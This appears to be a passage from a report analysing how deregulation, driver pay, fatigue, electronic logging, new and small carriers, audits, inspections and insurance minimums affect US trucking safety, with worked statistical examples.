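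Federal rules now allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Suppose a driver earns 50 cents a mile, averages 55 miles an hour, and normally spends three unpaid hours a day loading and waiting. One day he has to wait two extra hours at a warehouse.

| What the driver does | Unpaid hours | Driving hours | Average speed | Miles | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 3 | 11 | 55 mph | 605 | $302.50 |
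| Long wait, obeys the rules | 5 | 9 | 55 mph | 495 | $247.50 |
| Long wait, starts his log two hours late | 5 | 11 | 55 mph | 605 | $302.50 |
| Long wait, drives faster | 5 | 9 | 67 mph | 605 | $302.50 |

Obeying the rules costs the driver $55. He can get the money back by hiding two hours of waiting and working a 16-hour day, or by averaging 67 miles an hour, which on most routes means speeding. If he were paid $21.61 for every hour of work instead, he would earn the same $302.50 in a legal 14-hour day no matter how long the warehouse kept him waiting. He would have no financial reason to speed, although he could still earn more by working past the legal limit. The warehouse would also have more reason to hurry if someone charged it for the driver's time.

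A pay cut could lead a driver to work either more hours or fewer. A driver who needs $300 a day and earns 50 cents a mile has to drive 600 miles, which takes just under 11 hours at 55 miles an hour. If his pay falls by 14 percent to 43 cents, he has to drive nearly 700 miles, which takes 12.7 hours. But the cut also reduces his earnings from an extra hour of driving from $27.50 to $23.65, so a driver without a fixed income target may choose to work fewer hours.

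Belzer and colleagues found signs in their survey that higher pay lengthens drivers' hours up to a point and then shortens them. Drivers worked about 49 hours a week at 20 cents a mile, 65 hours at 31.4 cents and 51 hours at 42.1 cents. Hours fell with higher pay only above 31.4 cents, although Belzer and colleagues wrote that this "demonstrates conclusively" that higher pay makes longer hours less likely. The average driver in their sample earned 29.5 cents, so by their estimates a small pay cut would have slightly shortened his week. Pay also explained only a small part of the differences in hours, as the National Academies noted of a later analysis of the same survey.

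### GAO's two driver surveys

GAO tested parts of both routes using other organizations' surveys. The first covered about 1,300 drivers of long-haul trucks serving Florida in 1989. Among drivers aged 21 to 39, 135 had been in an accident in the previous year for every 1,000 who had not, compared with 82 among those aged 50 and over. The younger drivers' odds of an accident were about 1.6 times as high. Drivers with 13 or fewer years of experience had similarly higher odds than those with more than 20.

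These groups are very broad, and a driver with 12 years of experience is not a novice. GAO found no further statistically reliable difference between drivers in their twenties and those in their thirties. It had no mileage data for this analysis, so the younger drivers may have had more accidents partly because they drove more.

The second survey, from 1988, included more than 26,000 interviews at 21 locations around the country, mostly with drivers who hauled full loads over long distances. GAO compared company drivers who earned less than 18.5 cents a mile with those who earned more.

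| In the previous 90 days | Under 18.5 cents a mile | 18.5 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the group | 591 | 6,593 |
| Cited or warned for speeding | 15.6 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Cited or warned over their logbook | 4.1 percent | 2.1 percent |

The lower-paid drivers had about twice the odds of each kind of citation, and the speeding result held among drivers who covered similar distances in a year. Citations miss most violations of the hours rules, so GAO also added up how long each driver had driven that day and how much longer he expected to drive. About 31 percent of company drivers would apparently exceed the limit. The share was 36 percent among drivers earning less than 17 cents a mile and 28 percent among those earning more than 24.4 cents.

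Pay was not related to violations in the same way for owner-operators. Their earnings were unrelated to logbook citations, and the lowest earners did not have the most speeding citations. GAO could not explain the speeding pattern. Owner-operators often receive a share of the revenue from a load and pay for their own fuel and repairs, so revenue per mile is a poor guide to what they take home. Among company drivers under 32, apparent hours violations became slightly more common as pay rose.

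The speeding result also had a threshold. Among company drivers earning more than 18.5 cents, the better paid were no less likely to speed, and only 8 percent of company drivers (591) earned less than that. If those 591 had been cited for speeding as rarely as the rest, about 5 percent fewer drivers would have had speeding citations. A general fall in wages might therefore have little effect on speeding unless it pushed many more drivers below the threshold.

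### The J.B. Hunt pay raise

J.B. Hunt, one of the largest truckload firms, used to hire people with no experience, train them and pay them little. In 1997 it raised pay to attract better drivers and keep them longer. Drivers who received the raise got 38 percent more per mile on average. Belzer and colleagues followed 11,540 of the firm's drivers over the 13 months before and the 13 months after the raise.

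After J.B. Hunt raised driver pay, crashes and turnover both fell by about half, and drivers' average age rose from 38.0 to 41.6. These results are the most striking evidence that pay affects safety, but the raise was only one of several changes. The company also screened applicants more carefully, got rid of drivers who did not meet its standards and promised to send drivers home within two weeks of a request. The National Academies add that the study had no comparison group of similar drivers at another firm, and that its main analysis could not account for how much experience drivers had when they were hired.

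Belzer and colleagues had experience data for drivers who worked at the firm after the pay raise. Among all drivers, a 10 percent higher starting pay rate was associated with a 34 percent lower crash risk. Among the drivers with experience data, the risk was still about 30 percent lower after accounting for experience, so experience alone does not explain the result. The firm may have paid more to drivers who were better in ways the data did not record.

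Drivers averaged 9,155 miles a month before the raise and 9,190 after it. If higher pay had worked mainly by letting them drive fewer hours and rest more, their mileage should have fallen. The figures fit better with changes in who was driving or how they drove.

Belzer and colleagues also compared 102 truckload firms and analyzed a survey of 247 drivers at Midwestern truck stops. Their estimates vary widely.

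| Comparison | Difference in crashes with 10 percent higher pay per mile |
|---|---|
| J.B. Hunt drivers with different starting rates | 34 percent lower risk |
| J.B. Hunt drivers who received raises | 6 percent lower risk |
| Truckload firms with different pay rates | 5 percent fewer crashes |
| Drivers in the truck-stop survey | 21 percent lower risk |

The gap between the two J.B. Hunt figures suggests that higher pay improved safety mostly by bringing in safer drivers. Even the 6 percent figure may be too high, because the drivers who received raises tended to be safer anyway. Faulkiner and Belzer later studied a large truckload firm with two pay systems and also found that higher pay helped the firm keep experienced drivers, who had lower crash costs. In the truck-stop survey, the estimate for pay was statistically significant, but the model as a whole was not.

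Ryley and Belzer used data from 2018 to repeat the comparison of firms, and found fewer crashes at firms with better benefits. But firms that paid more per mile had more crashes, the reverse of the 1998 result. Ryley and Belzer suggested that missing data on unpaid work might explain this.

The J.B. Hunt result is also hard to apply to a whole industry. When one firm raises pay, it can hire good drivers away from its rivals, whose safety may then get worse. If every firm raises pay by the same amount, drivers have no new reason to switch firms, and the industry gets better drivers only if higher pay attracts or keeps people who would otherwise do something else. By the same logic, the wage cuts of the 1980s would have made trucking as a whole less safe mainly by pushing good drivers out of the occupation or by changing how the remaining drivers behaved.

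*Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* compared counties rather than individual firms and found fewer crashes among carriers in counties where drivers earned relatively more. But counties also differ in their roads and traffic, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pay.

The National Academies concluded that the research could not establish whether the way firms pay drivers affects safety in long-distance trucking. Nearly all truckload firms pay by the mile or load, and drivers who earn an hourly wage are a poor comparison because they mostly work regular routes and sleep at home. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it doesn't show that pay is unimportant. There is reasonably good evidence that a firm can improve its own safety by paying more, but much weaker evidence on how pay affects safety across the industry.

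### Fatigue and crashes

In a federal study of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, investigators judged that the truck driver was fatigued in 13 percent of cases and driving too fast for the conditions in 23 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20 percent of truck and bus crashes involve fatigue. The fatigue figures are closer to an upper limit on the share of crashes that fatigue causes, because some crashes involving tired drivers have other causes. If fatigue caused 13 percent of crashes and competition made such crashes a quarter more common, the total number of crashes would rise by about 3 percent.

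The National Academies describe two studies of how risk changes during a working day. One compared drivers who had crashed with drivers who had not and found that crash risk roughly tripled in the 11th hour of driving at three truckload firms. The other used cameras and sensors to record near-crashes and other driving errors. It found little difference between the 8th and 11th hours of driving, but errors became more common as total working hours, including other work, increased. If that is right, a long wait at a warehouse can make a driver more dangerous even within the 11-hour driving limit.

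However, in a 1987 study cited by Moses and Savage, University of Michigan researchers concluded that there was no simple link between fatigue and accidents. Drivers who had been at the wheel for more than three and a half hours made up a smaller share of crashes at dawn, when fatigue should be at its worst, than at any other time of day.

This is good evidence against the idea that long spells of driving explain dawn crashes, but weaker evidence against fatigue itself. A driver who sets off at 4 a.m. after a short night has been driving for only two hours by 6 a.m. but may be very tired. In a later Australian study cited by the National Academies, driving between midnight and 6 a.m. was associated with about three times the risk of a crash. Schedules that disrupt sleep may therefore matter more than the length of a single drive.

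### Electronic logging

For decades, drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made it easy to cheat. From December 18, 2017, the government required nearly all long-haul trucks to carry an electronic device that records when the truck is moving. Regulators expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested the effects of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate with data from four million roadside inspections and federal crash records. Their comparison group was eight of the largest firms, many of which had installed the devices years earlier. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that among carriers with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43 percent, but violations for speeding and other unsafe driving rose by 26 percent. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate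 Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers say the most serious hours violations fell by more than 50 percent once strict enforcement began in April 2018.

Crashes rose by 11.6 percent among independent owner-operators and by 9 percent among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks after electronic logging devices became mandatory, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. This is consistent with the earlier example. The device makes it harder for the driver to hide extra hours at the wheel, but he can still recover his lost $55 by driving faster.

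The rise in crashes is less certain than the fall in hours violations. Small carriers differ from the eight giant carriers in many ways, and 2018 was a busy year for freight. High freight prices may have led independent drivers to break more rules, as in Scott and Nyaga's study, and small carriers may have had more crashes because they drove more miles. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, a critic who accepted the crash findings said he had seen speeding violations fall. He credited systems, often sold with the logging devices, that let managers see how fast a truck is going.

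### Pressure on drivers before 1980

Many drivers who had worked both before and after deregulation thought it had made their jobs more dangerous. In a survey that Moses and Savage describe, drivers tended to agree that economic pressure had led them to adopt less safe practices since 1980. One of the two researchers worked for the Regular Common Carrier Conference, a trucking industry group that also paid for the Florida survey.

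Moses and Savage gave good reasons for caution about the drivers' answers. The drivers had to remember conditions six years earlier, and people recall recent events more vividly. Their wages had also fallen, so they had reason to blame the new system for other problems. A survey published in 1970, when the ICC still controlled prices and entry, had found similar effects of economic pressure on safety practices.

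The 1970 survey shows that drivers felt pressure to cut corners even under regulation. Pay by the mile creates some of that pressure whether or not freight prices are regulated. The fall in wages suggests that the pressure may have grown after 1980, but neither survey can show by how much. To measure the change, researchers would have had to ask drivers the same questions before and after deregulation.

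## New and small trucking firms

The *Motor Carrier Act* brought thousands of new firms into trucking within a few years. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*, citing the Department of Transportation, counts 18,045 general freight carriers in 1980 and 30,481 at the end of 1984. So at least 41 percent of the 1984 carriers had entered after 1980, and the true share was higher because some older firms had closed. Moore puts the number of licensed carriers at more than 40,000 by 1990, more than double the 1980 number.

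Some of these firms had been operating before the ICC licensed them. Truckers could haul farm goods without ICC approval, so a company that had done so for years might look new when it got its first license in 1982.

The number of carriers doubled during the 1990s, according to federal records cited in Overdrive's *A Fairer Shake*. *A Firm Size and Safety Performance Profile of the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry* (Cantor, 2014) sorts about 1.38 million firms in a federal safety database by size as of June 2014. Of these, 56 percent had one truck and 89 percent had five or fewer. The total is not comparable with Moore's 40,000, because the database includes private carriers, which move their owners' goods and never needed an ICC license. Only about 463,000 of the 1.38 million firms had complete data.

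New registrations then doubled during the pandemic, from an average of 8,500 a month in 2019 to 17,000 a month in 2021, according to fccr.co's *New Carriers See Increased Crash Rates, FMCSA Data Reveals*. (The FMCSA is the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration.) Firms with a single truck made up most of the increase. A driver who leaves a carrier to work under his own registration adds a firm without adding a truck, so the number of firms can grow much faster than truck traffic.

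### Crash rates in the first years

Corsi and Fanara presented the best-known study of new firms at the 1987 Northwestern conference. According to Moses and Savage, the study found that firms founded in 1985 had 0.246 accidents per million vehicle-miles that year, 47 percent more than the 0.167 for firms founded in 1980 and 1981. By their fifth year, firms had about the same accident rate as much older firms.

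Both rates are far below GAO's average of 1.13 for the mid-1980s, probably because the two studies counted different kinds of accidents. The gap between new and older firms is therefore more informative than either rate.

Corsi and Fanara also found no statistically significant link between the new firms' higher accident rates and the kinds of safety violations that might cause accidents. Violations may be a poor measure of care. *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992) reports that, according to federal inspectors, many small firms worked safely but did not know the rules well enough to keep the right paperwork. The extra danger may also come from legal practices, such as hiring inexperienced drivers because they cost less.

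### Do new firms learn, or do the dangerous ones close?

The fall in accident rates with age could reflect learning, as owners find out which drivers to avoid and how often the brakes need attention. It could also occur without any firm improving, if dangerous firms tend to close and leave safer ones behind. Corsi and Fanara could not separate these explanations because they compared different firms in a single year, and their older group could include only firms that had survived until 1985.

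Suppose two-thirds of new firms always have 0.167 accidents per million miles, the other third always have 0.404, and every firm drives the same distance. Their combined rate is 0.246. If the more dangerous third all close within five years, the combined rate falls to 0.167. It would fall by the same amount if no firm closed and every firm cut its accident rate by 32 percent.

The firms founded in 1980 and 1981 may also have been safer from the start. By 1985, newcomers had been competing for drivers for several years, and the quality of recruits was probably falling.

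To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to follow all the firms founded in a given year, including those that later closed, and record their miles and accidents every year. They could then split the gap into two parts:

R₁(all) − R₅(survivors) = [R₁(all) − R₁(survivors)] + [R₁(survivors) − R₅(survivors)]

R₁ is the accident rate in the first year, R₅ is the rate in the fifth, and the survivors are the firms still operating in the fifth year. The left-hand bracket measures selection, which is how much safer the survivors already were when they started. The right-hand bracket measures how much they improved. If the survivors had started at a rate of 0.200, selection would account for 0.046 of the 0.079 gap and improvement for 0.033. The right-hand bracket would also include gains from better roads or trucks, so to isolate learning, researchers would need to subtract any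 improvement at long-established firms over the same years.

If new firms learn to operate more safely, teaching their owners about safety could prevent some crashes. If instead the dangerous firms close, a stricter test at entry would do more good, provided that examiners could tell which applicants were dangerous.

Later federal studies gave mixed support to the idea that new firms are more dangerous. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Safety "Learning Curve" for New Carriers* (2000) reports that a 1998 study found far more violations among carriers with less than two years' experience, but no link between a carrier's age and its accident rate. A study in 2000 did find a link, as nearly half of new carriers had accident rates in the worst quarter, compared with less than a quarter of experienced carriers. New carriers are mostly small, though, so this difference may partly reflect the erratic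 accident rates of small firms.

Moses and Savage found the opposite pattern in a 1992 study of 13,053 firms that had federal audits between 1986 and 1989. By their estimates, a firm twice as old as another had about 12 percent more accidents per mile and 4 percent more deaths and injuries. They suggested that a new firm may have to offer unusually good and safe service to win its first customers, while an old firm can rely on its reputation.

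This result is weaker than the sample size suggests. Moses and Savage could date firms only from their incorporation, which excluded a third of the firms and made an old family business look new if it had incorporated recently. The firms they studied were also 12 to 15 years old on average, and their method assumed that accident rates either rise or fall steadily with age. If rates fall during a firm's first five years and then rise slowly over the next twenty, both studies could be right. New firms probably crash more in their first few years, but there is little evidence on how much of the later improvement comes from learning.

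### Firm size and type of freight

The evidence on firm size comes from much larger samples. In *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, Savage summarizes his 1994 study with Moses, which used federal records on 75,000 firms. The largest firms had about half the crash rate of the smallest. Private carriers had a crash rate 20 percent lower than that of for-hire carriers. Savage attributes this difference to private carriers having their own cargo at risk in a crash.

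Private carriers also do not have to bid against other truckers for each load, which may leave them more money and time for safety. If so, deregulation could have raised the crash rate slightly by making for-hire trucking cheap enough to replace companies' own fleets. For example, if private carriers had 0.8 crashes per million miles and for-hire carriers had 1.0, moving a tenth of all truck miles from private to for-hire carriers would raise the overall rate by 0.02, or about 2 percent.

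The 1992 study suggests that small size alone does not make a firm dangerous. The table shows average accidents per million miles for some of the study's size groups, each containing a tenth of the firms.

| Miles the firm's trucks drove in a year | General freight | Other freight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 11.16 | 3.55 |
| 100,000 to 140,000 | 5.70 | 3.88 |
| 300,000 to 450,000 | 4.40 | 3.59 |
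| 725,000 to 1.4 million | 4.48 | 3.87 |
| Above 1.4 million | 7.12 | 3.38 |

Among firms that specialized in particular goods, the smallest had almost the same accident rate as the largest, but among firms that would carry almost anything, the smallest had by far the highest rate. Moses and Savage reasoned that good small firms usually specialize because they can build a reputation with a few regular customers, while bad ones move toward general freight, where many customers use a trucker once and never learn much about it.

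The largest general freight firms had a high accident rate because many of them collect small shipments around cities, where trucks have a lot of minor collisions. At one such firm, the accident rate was five times as high for local work as for long-distance work, and at another it was twelve times as high. The increase among the largest firms came entirely from accidents that damaged property.

GAO found a smaller gap between large and small firms.

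| Miles driven in a year | Firms | Accidents | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 million | 186 | 332 | 1.37 |
| 2.5 to 5 million | 120 | 541 | 1.23 |
| 5 to 10 million | 118 | 1,102 | 1.24 |
| Above 10 million | 179 | 7,757 | 1.11 |
| All firms | 603 | 9,732 | 1.14 |

The smallest firms' rate was 20 percent above the average for the whole sample. But a firm in this group could have about 25 trucks, each driven 100,000 miles a year, which would put it among the largest tenth of firms in the 1992 study. GAO therefore provides little evidence about firms with one or two trucks, which make up most of the industry.

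GAO also calculated that more accidents could be prevented at large firms than at small ones. If the 18 large carriers with the worst accident rates had improved to the level that three-quarters of large carriers already met, they would have had 507 fewer accidents. The 186 smallest firms had 332 accidents in total.

### Leased trucks and outside drivers

A trucking firm can expand without buying trucks by hiring owner-operators, who bring their own. In GAO's sample, firms that spent more than half their revenue on leased trucks and outside drivers had 1.38 accidents per million miles, 21 percent above the average. The rate was 15 percent above average for firms that used owner-operators for most of their miles.

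Firms that spent between 10 and 50 percent of revenue on leasing had the lowest accident rate, 0.97, compared with 1.13 for firms that spent less than 10 percent. It is therefore hard to blame leasing itself. Firms that lease nearly everything may have less control over maintenance and drivers' hours, or they may do more long-distance general freight work, which had higher accident rates anyway.

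Owner-operators may also be more tempted to break the rules, as Scott and Nyaga's study of freight prices suggested. The National Academies cite substantial evidence that large carriers comply better with safety rules, even though their drivers quit more often.

### Recent crash data by fleet size

FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* (2025) ranked carriers by crashes per driver from January through November 2025. Among carriers with more than 500 drivers, the ten worst had about 4.9 to 6.6 crashes per 100 drivers. Among those with 250 to 500 drivers, the ten worst all had more than 7, and one had 11.9. FreightWaves concluded that midsize carriers were far more likely to crash.

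Lists of the worst firms cannot support that conclusion. Chance affects smaller firms' crash rates more, so the worst midsize carriers would tend to look worse than the worst large ones even if the two groups were equally safe on average. The midsize carrier at the top of its list had 33 crashes among 278 drivers. Chance alone typically changes a count of 33 by about 6, which would change that carrier's rate by 2 crashes per 100 drivers. For a large carrier on the other list, with 270 crashes among 4,390 drivers, chance would typically change the rate by less than 0.4 crashes per 100 drivers.

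The rankings also ignore how far each driver travels, and they leave out nearly all carriers because they cover only those with at least 250 drivers. The driver counts come from forms that carriers have to update every two years, so a growing carrier with an outdated form will look more dangerous than it is. This problem may get worse for a while because the FMCSA has paused enforcement of updates due on or after June 1, 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). The recent figures are compatible with the older finding that smaller firms crash more, but they add little to it.

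### How far newcomers can move the national rate

Even if new firms are much more dangerous than others, they affect the national accident rate only in proportion to the miles they drive. Let w be their share of all truck miles and k their accident rate divided by everyone else's. Compared with a situation in which new firms were as safe as the rest, the national rate is higher by

w × (k − 1)

In Corsi and Fanara's figures, the rate is 0.246 for new firms and 0.167 for other firms, so k, the ratio of the two, is about 1.47. If new firms drive 2 percent of the miles, the national rate is 0.98 × 0.167 + 0.02 × 0.246 = 0.1686, which is 0.9 percent above 0.167. If they drive 10 percent, the national rate is 0.1749, which is 4.7 percent above 0.167.

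| New firms' accident rate | Rise in national rate if they drive 2 percent of miles | Rise if they drive 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 times that of other firms | 0.9 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 2 times | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 times | 4 percent | 20 percent |

The national rate of fatal truck accidents rose 8 percent in 1981 and fell 11 percent in 1982, so an increase of 1 percent, or even 5 percent, would have been hard to notice.

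New and small firms usually account for a much smaller share of miles than of firms. The smallest firms in GAO's sample made up 31 percent of the firms but drove 3 percent of the miles. New firms may have driven closer to 10 percent of the miles in the early 1980s, when at least two in five general freight carriers were new.

Moses and Savage expected the effect to fade because fewer firms would enter each year than in the first years after 1980. They were wrong about the number of entrants, since there were 17,000 registrations a month in 2021, but they may still have been right that the effect on national accidents would be small. According to FMCSA figures reported by fccr.co, firms that entered in 2018 were involved in about 1.3 percent of large truck and bus crashes that year and 3.5 percent in 2021. Their share of all crashes would be expected to rise as firms that had started partway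 through 2018 operated for full years and added trucks, though the article mistakenly calls the increase a rising crash rate.

### Firms that reopen under new names

Some firms that register as new, known in the industry as chameleon carriers, are old firms with bad records. The owner closes the business, registers again under another name and often keeps the same trucks and drivers. The government tracks a firm's crashes and violations by the USDOT number assigned at registration, so a firm with a new number starts with a clean record.

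Free entry probably made it more attractive for trucking firms with bad records to start over under new names. Before 1980, an owner who gave up his operating rights lost a valuable asset. Once a license cost little, an owner with a bad reputation had much less to lose by starting over. Suppose crashes have raised a ten-truck firm's annual insurance bill by $3,000 per truck. If a new name gets rid of the surcharge and costs $5,000 to set up, the owner saves $25,000 in the first year. Insurers can respond by charging every new firm more, but then careful newcomers also pay higher premiums.

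A trucking firm could also delay federal scrutiny by operating under a new name. In 2000, the computer system that helped choose carriers for federal audits required 30 months of data on a carrier before flagging it, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

Chameleon carriers also distort the evidence on new firms. When one closes and reopens under a new registration number, researchers see a dangerous old firm disappear and a dangerous new one arrive, although the same trucks are still on the road. This makes new firms look less safe, and it makes dangerous firms seem to leave the industry more often than they do. To avoid the problem, researchers would have to track owners and trucks as well as registration numbers.

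In 2026 the FMCSA began moving carriers to a new registration system called Motus, intended to provide a single portal and tighter fraud controls. The rollout has been difficult. The agency paused enforcement of the updates carriers must file every two years to give itself time to stabilize the system, and it warned carriers about fake Motus websites. In October, *Heller: Motus has promise despite kinks* (Heller, 2026) still described early glitches.

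Congress has also considered giving the government new powers. According to Betham's *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers* (2026), the SAFE Act would help the FMCSA detect fraudulent applicants before they enter the market. The REVOKE Act would let the Secretary of Transportation inactivate certain USDOT numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

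Identity checks should stop applicants who invent a person or use a stolen name. They will do less against an owner who registers a new firm in the name of a willing relative, because the relative is real. To catch him, the agency would have to notice that the new firm shares trucks, drivers or an address with one that has just closed. Such matches can be innocent, since a careful newcomer may buy a failed firm's trucks.

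## Audits, inspections, insurance and liability as checks on trucking firms

A trucking firm saves money by neglecting its brakes only if nobody penalizes it for doing so. Customers often can't, because they see the delivery but not the repair records. Government auditors, roadside inspectors, insurers and crash victims' lawyers see more of what a firm does, and all of them can make neglect more expensive. The more effectively they do this, the less lower profits should affect safety.

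### Federal audits

An auditor checks how a firm manages safety, including its records of drivers' hours, repairs and past crashes. A firm that does badly may get a poor safety rating, instruction in the rules or a penalty. In the early 1990s, auditors recommended enforcement or education for about 2,000 firms a year. Savage reports that his 1997 study with Moses found that these firms lowered their crash rates by 43 percent as a result. The benefits were more than four times the combined costs to the government and the firms.

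The best predictors of safety in the audit were investigating each crash to decide whether the driver needed discipline or retraining, and enforcing the limits on working hours. Neither requires expensive equipment, so the difference between safe and dangerous firms probably comes from management attention as well as money.

The main weakness of audits is that they reach few firms. Two thousand audits a year was a small number for an industry with more than 40,000 licensed carriers and many more private ones. Firms may also behave better because they fear an audit, but Moses and Savage thought this effect was modest, plausibly 25 percent of the direct effect and at most 50 percent. At 25 percent, deterrence would prevent one more crash for every four prevented at the firms chosen for action.

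### How much of the 43 percent is luck?

Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually bad one. A firm that has just had a lot of crashes is probably both more dangerous than average and unlucky. It tends to stay dangerous, but its crashes would usually fall even without an audit because the bad luck tends to pass.

Let m be the average number of crashes at comparable firms in some period, and V the variance of the firms' underlying crash numbers, with luck taken out. For a firm that had x crashes, the best guess for the next period is

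m + [V/(V + m)] × (x − m)

Suppose small firms average 2 crashes and V is also 2. A firm with 6 crashes should expect 4 in the next period, a fall of 33 percent without any change in how it operates. Now suppose the firms are ten times as large and vary by the same proportion, so that m is 20 and V is 200. A firm with 60 crashes should expect about 56, a fall of only 6 percent. Regression to the mean could therefore explain much of a 43 percent drop at small firms chosen because they had many crashes, but little of it at large ones.

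The audits looked mainly at management practices, which depend less on luck than crashes do, so the problem should be smaller. But a related study of firms that carried hazardous materials gives another reason to suspect that 43 percent is too high. Moses and Savage found that firms rated unsatisfactory had a crash rate 50 percent above that of other firms. If such a firm cut its rate by 43 percent, its rate would be about 14 percent below that of firms with better ratings. A thorough audit could have that effect, or the firms chosen for action may have started with rates much more than 50 percent above the rest. Luck could also explain part of the fall.

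If the benefits of audits are proportional to the fall in crashes, and were four times the costs when crashes fell 43 percent, a fall of about 11 percent would still cover the costs. The program would therefore roughly break even if three-quarters of the measured improvement were luck. Comparing the audited firms with equally bad firms that the auditors had not yet reached would give a better estimate of the audits' effect.

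### Roadside inspections

A roadside inspector sees the truck itself and the driver's log for that trip. If the brakes are dangerous or the driver has worked too long, the inspector can take the truck or driver off the road on the spot. Roadside inspections catch problems that would not show up in well-kept office records, but each one covers only one truck on one day.

Moses and Savage found that roadside inspections cost more than they were worth under the more realistic assumptions about how many crashes they prevented. The benefits exceeded the costs only under the most favorable assumptions. Carriers bore most of the cost because inspections delayed their trucks, including the safe ones.

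Savage recommended moving money from inspections to audits, and complained that the government was doing the reverse. He also wanted inspections to be shorter, in less predictable places, and more focused on the driver's condition. But he recommended this only if Congress or the regulators made the penalties for working too long much more severe, since working too long was the main violation inspectors found. A driver who is paid by the mile and expects a small fine can treat it as a cost of doing business.

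Inspections also provide information about firms that auditors have never visited, a benefit not included in a count of the crashes that inspections directly prevent.

### Why crash counts can't identify small dangerous firms

It might seem simplest to audit the firms that crash most. This works for large firms, but most firms are small and crashes are rare. If crashes happen independently and a firm expects m of them, the Poisson formula gives the chance of having exactly k:

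P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Take firms with two trucks, each driven 100,000 miles a year. Ordinary firms have 1 crash per million miles and dangerous firms have 2.

| Over two years | Ordinary firm | Dangerous firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no crash | 67 percent | 45 percent |
| Chance of one crash | 27 percent | 36 percent |
| Chance of two or more | 6 percent | 19 percent |

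Suppose 50 of 1,000 small firms are dangerous. A regulator who audits every firm with two or more crashes will visit about 68 firms, 58 of them ordinary firms that had bad luck, and will miss 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. Among firms with 200 trucks, an ordinary firm would average 40 crashes and a dangerous one 80. Chance typically changes a count of 40 by about 6, so dangerous firms of that size would be easy to tell from ordinary ones.

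Moses and Savage's 1996 paper, *Identifying dangerous trucking firms*, predicted crashes from a firm's characteristics, audit results and roadside record. It used data on 20,000 firms and a negative binomial regression, which is like a Poisson model but allows firms with the same predictors to differ in how dangerous they are. The roadside record included both the violations found in each inspection and how often inspectors stopped the firm's trucks per mile. Frequent stops are a warning sign because inspectors choose some trucks that look bad.

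The 2.5 percent of firms that did badly in both programs had twice the average crash rate of all other firms. A list of these firms is useful to auditors, but bringing them all down to the others' crash rate would prevent only a small share of the country's truck crashes. If they drove 2.5 percent of truck miles, that share would be about 2.4 percent. They probably drove less, since the most dangerous firms were generally small.

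### The federal scoring system

The federal government later built a similar idea into its Safety Measurement System. As FMCSA (2013) describes it, the system sorts two years of inspections and crashes into seven categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. It weights violations from 1 to 10 according to their link with crashes, and events from the last six months count three times as much as those more than a year old. It then ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections or crashes. A general freight carrier that ranks worse than 65 percent of this group on unsafe driving, working hours or crashes becomes a candidate for a warning or an investigation. In the other categories, the threshold is 80 percent.

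FMCSA tested the scores against later crashes.

| Category | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers above the threshold | Carriers below it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past crashes | 6.59 | 3.58 | +84 percent |
| Unsafe driving | 7.10 | 3.90 | +82 percent |
| Working hours | 6.97 | 4.00 | +74 percent |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.79 | 3.87 | +50 percent |
| Hazardous materials | 5.27 | 4.04 | +31 percent |
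| Driver fitness | 2.85 | 4.43 | −36 percent |
| Drugs and alcohol | 2.81 | 5.25 | −47 percent |

The first four categories predict crashes reasonably well. FMCSA wrote that the others had a "weaker relationship to crash risk", but in the last two, driver fitness and drugs and alcohol, carriers with bad scores actually crashed less. Driver fitness includes expired medical certificates, and a firm can be careless about those without being careless on the road. That doesn't explain the result for drugs and alcohol, which may depend more on which carriers inspectors test than on how dangerous drunk drivers are.

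FMCSA also classified 6,731 carriers with bad scores in several categories as high risk. These carriers, 2.4 percent of those it studied, had 8.15 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 3.58 for all carriers. This is close to what Moses and Savage had found 17 years earlier with a different method.

But about 42 percent of the carriers had too little data for a score in any category. The crash category required at least two crashes in two years, so four out of five of the dangerous two-truck firms in the example would have no crash score. The system also counted every crash, including those the truck driver could not have prevented.

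### Insurance as a safety rule

Insurers can reach firms that inspectors rarely see, because a carrier cannot legally operate without a policy. The *Motor Carrier Act* of 1980 made the insurance requirement a safety measure as well as a way to pay victims. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (2026) quotes, in its findings, the committee report on the 1980 law, which expressed the hope that higher insurance requirements would encourage carriers to make their equipment safer.

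Trucking firms that haul ordinary freight must carry at least $750,000 in liability insurance. C.H. Robinson (2026), one of the country's largest freight brokers, notes that this minimum has not risen since 1980. US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so the minimum would have to be around $3 million to have kept up with inflation.

The earlier example shows why the amount of insurance matters. The firm had only $580,000 to lose, and one crash in 100 cost $2.02 million. Without insurance, it had 12.5 crashes a year instead of 10. If it buys $750,000 of coverage and the insurer knows exactly how dangerous it is, each crash it expects to have costs it an average of $33,100 in premiums and its own losses. Under the same square-root rule, it has 11 crashes a year. With $3 million of coverage, it has 10.

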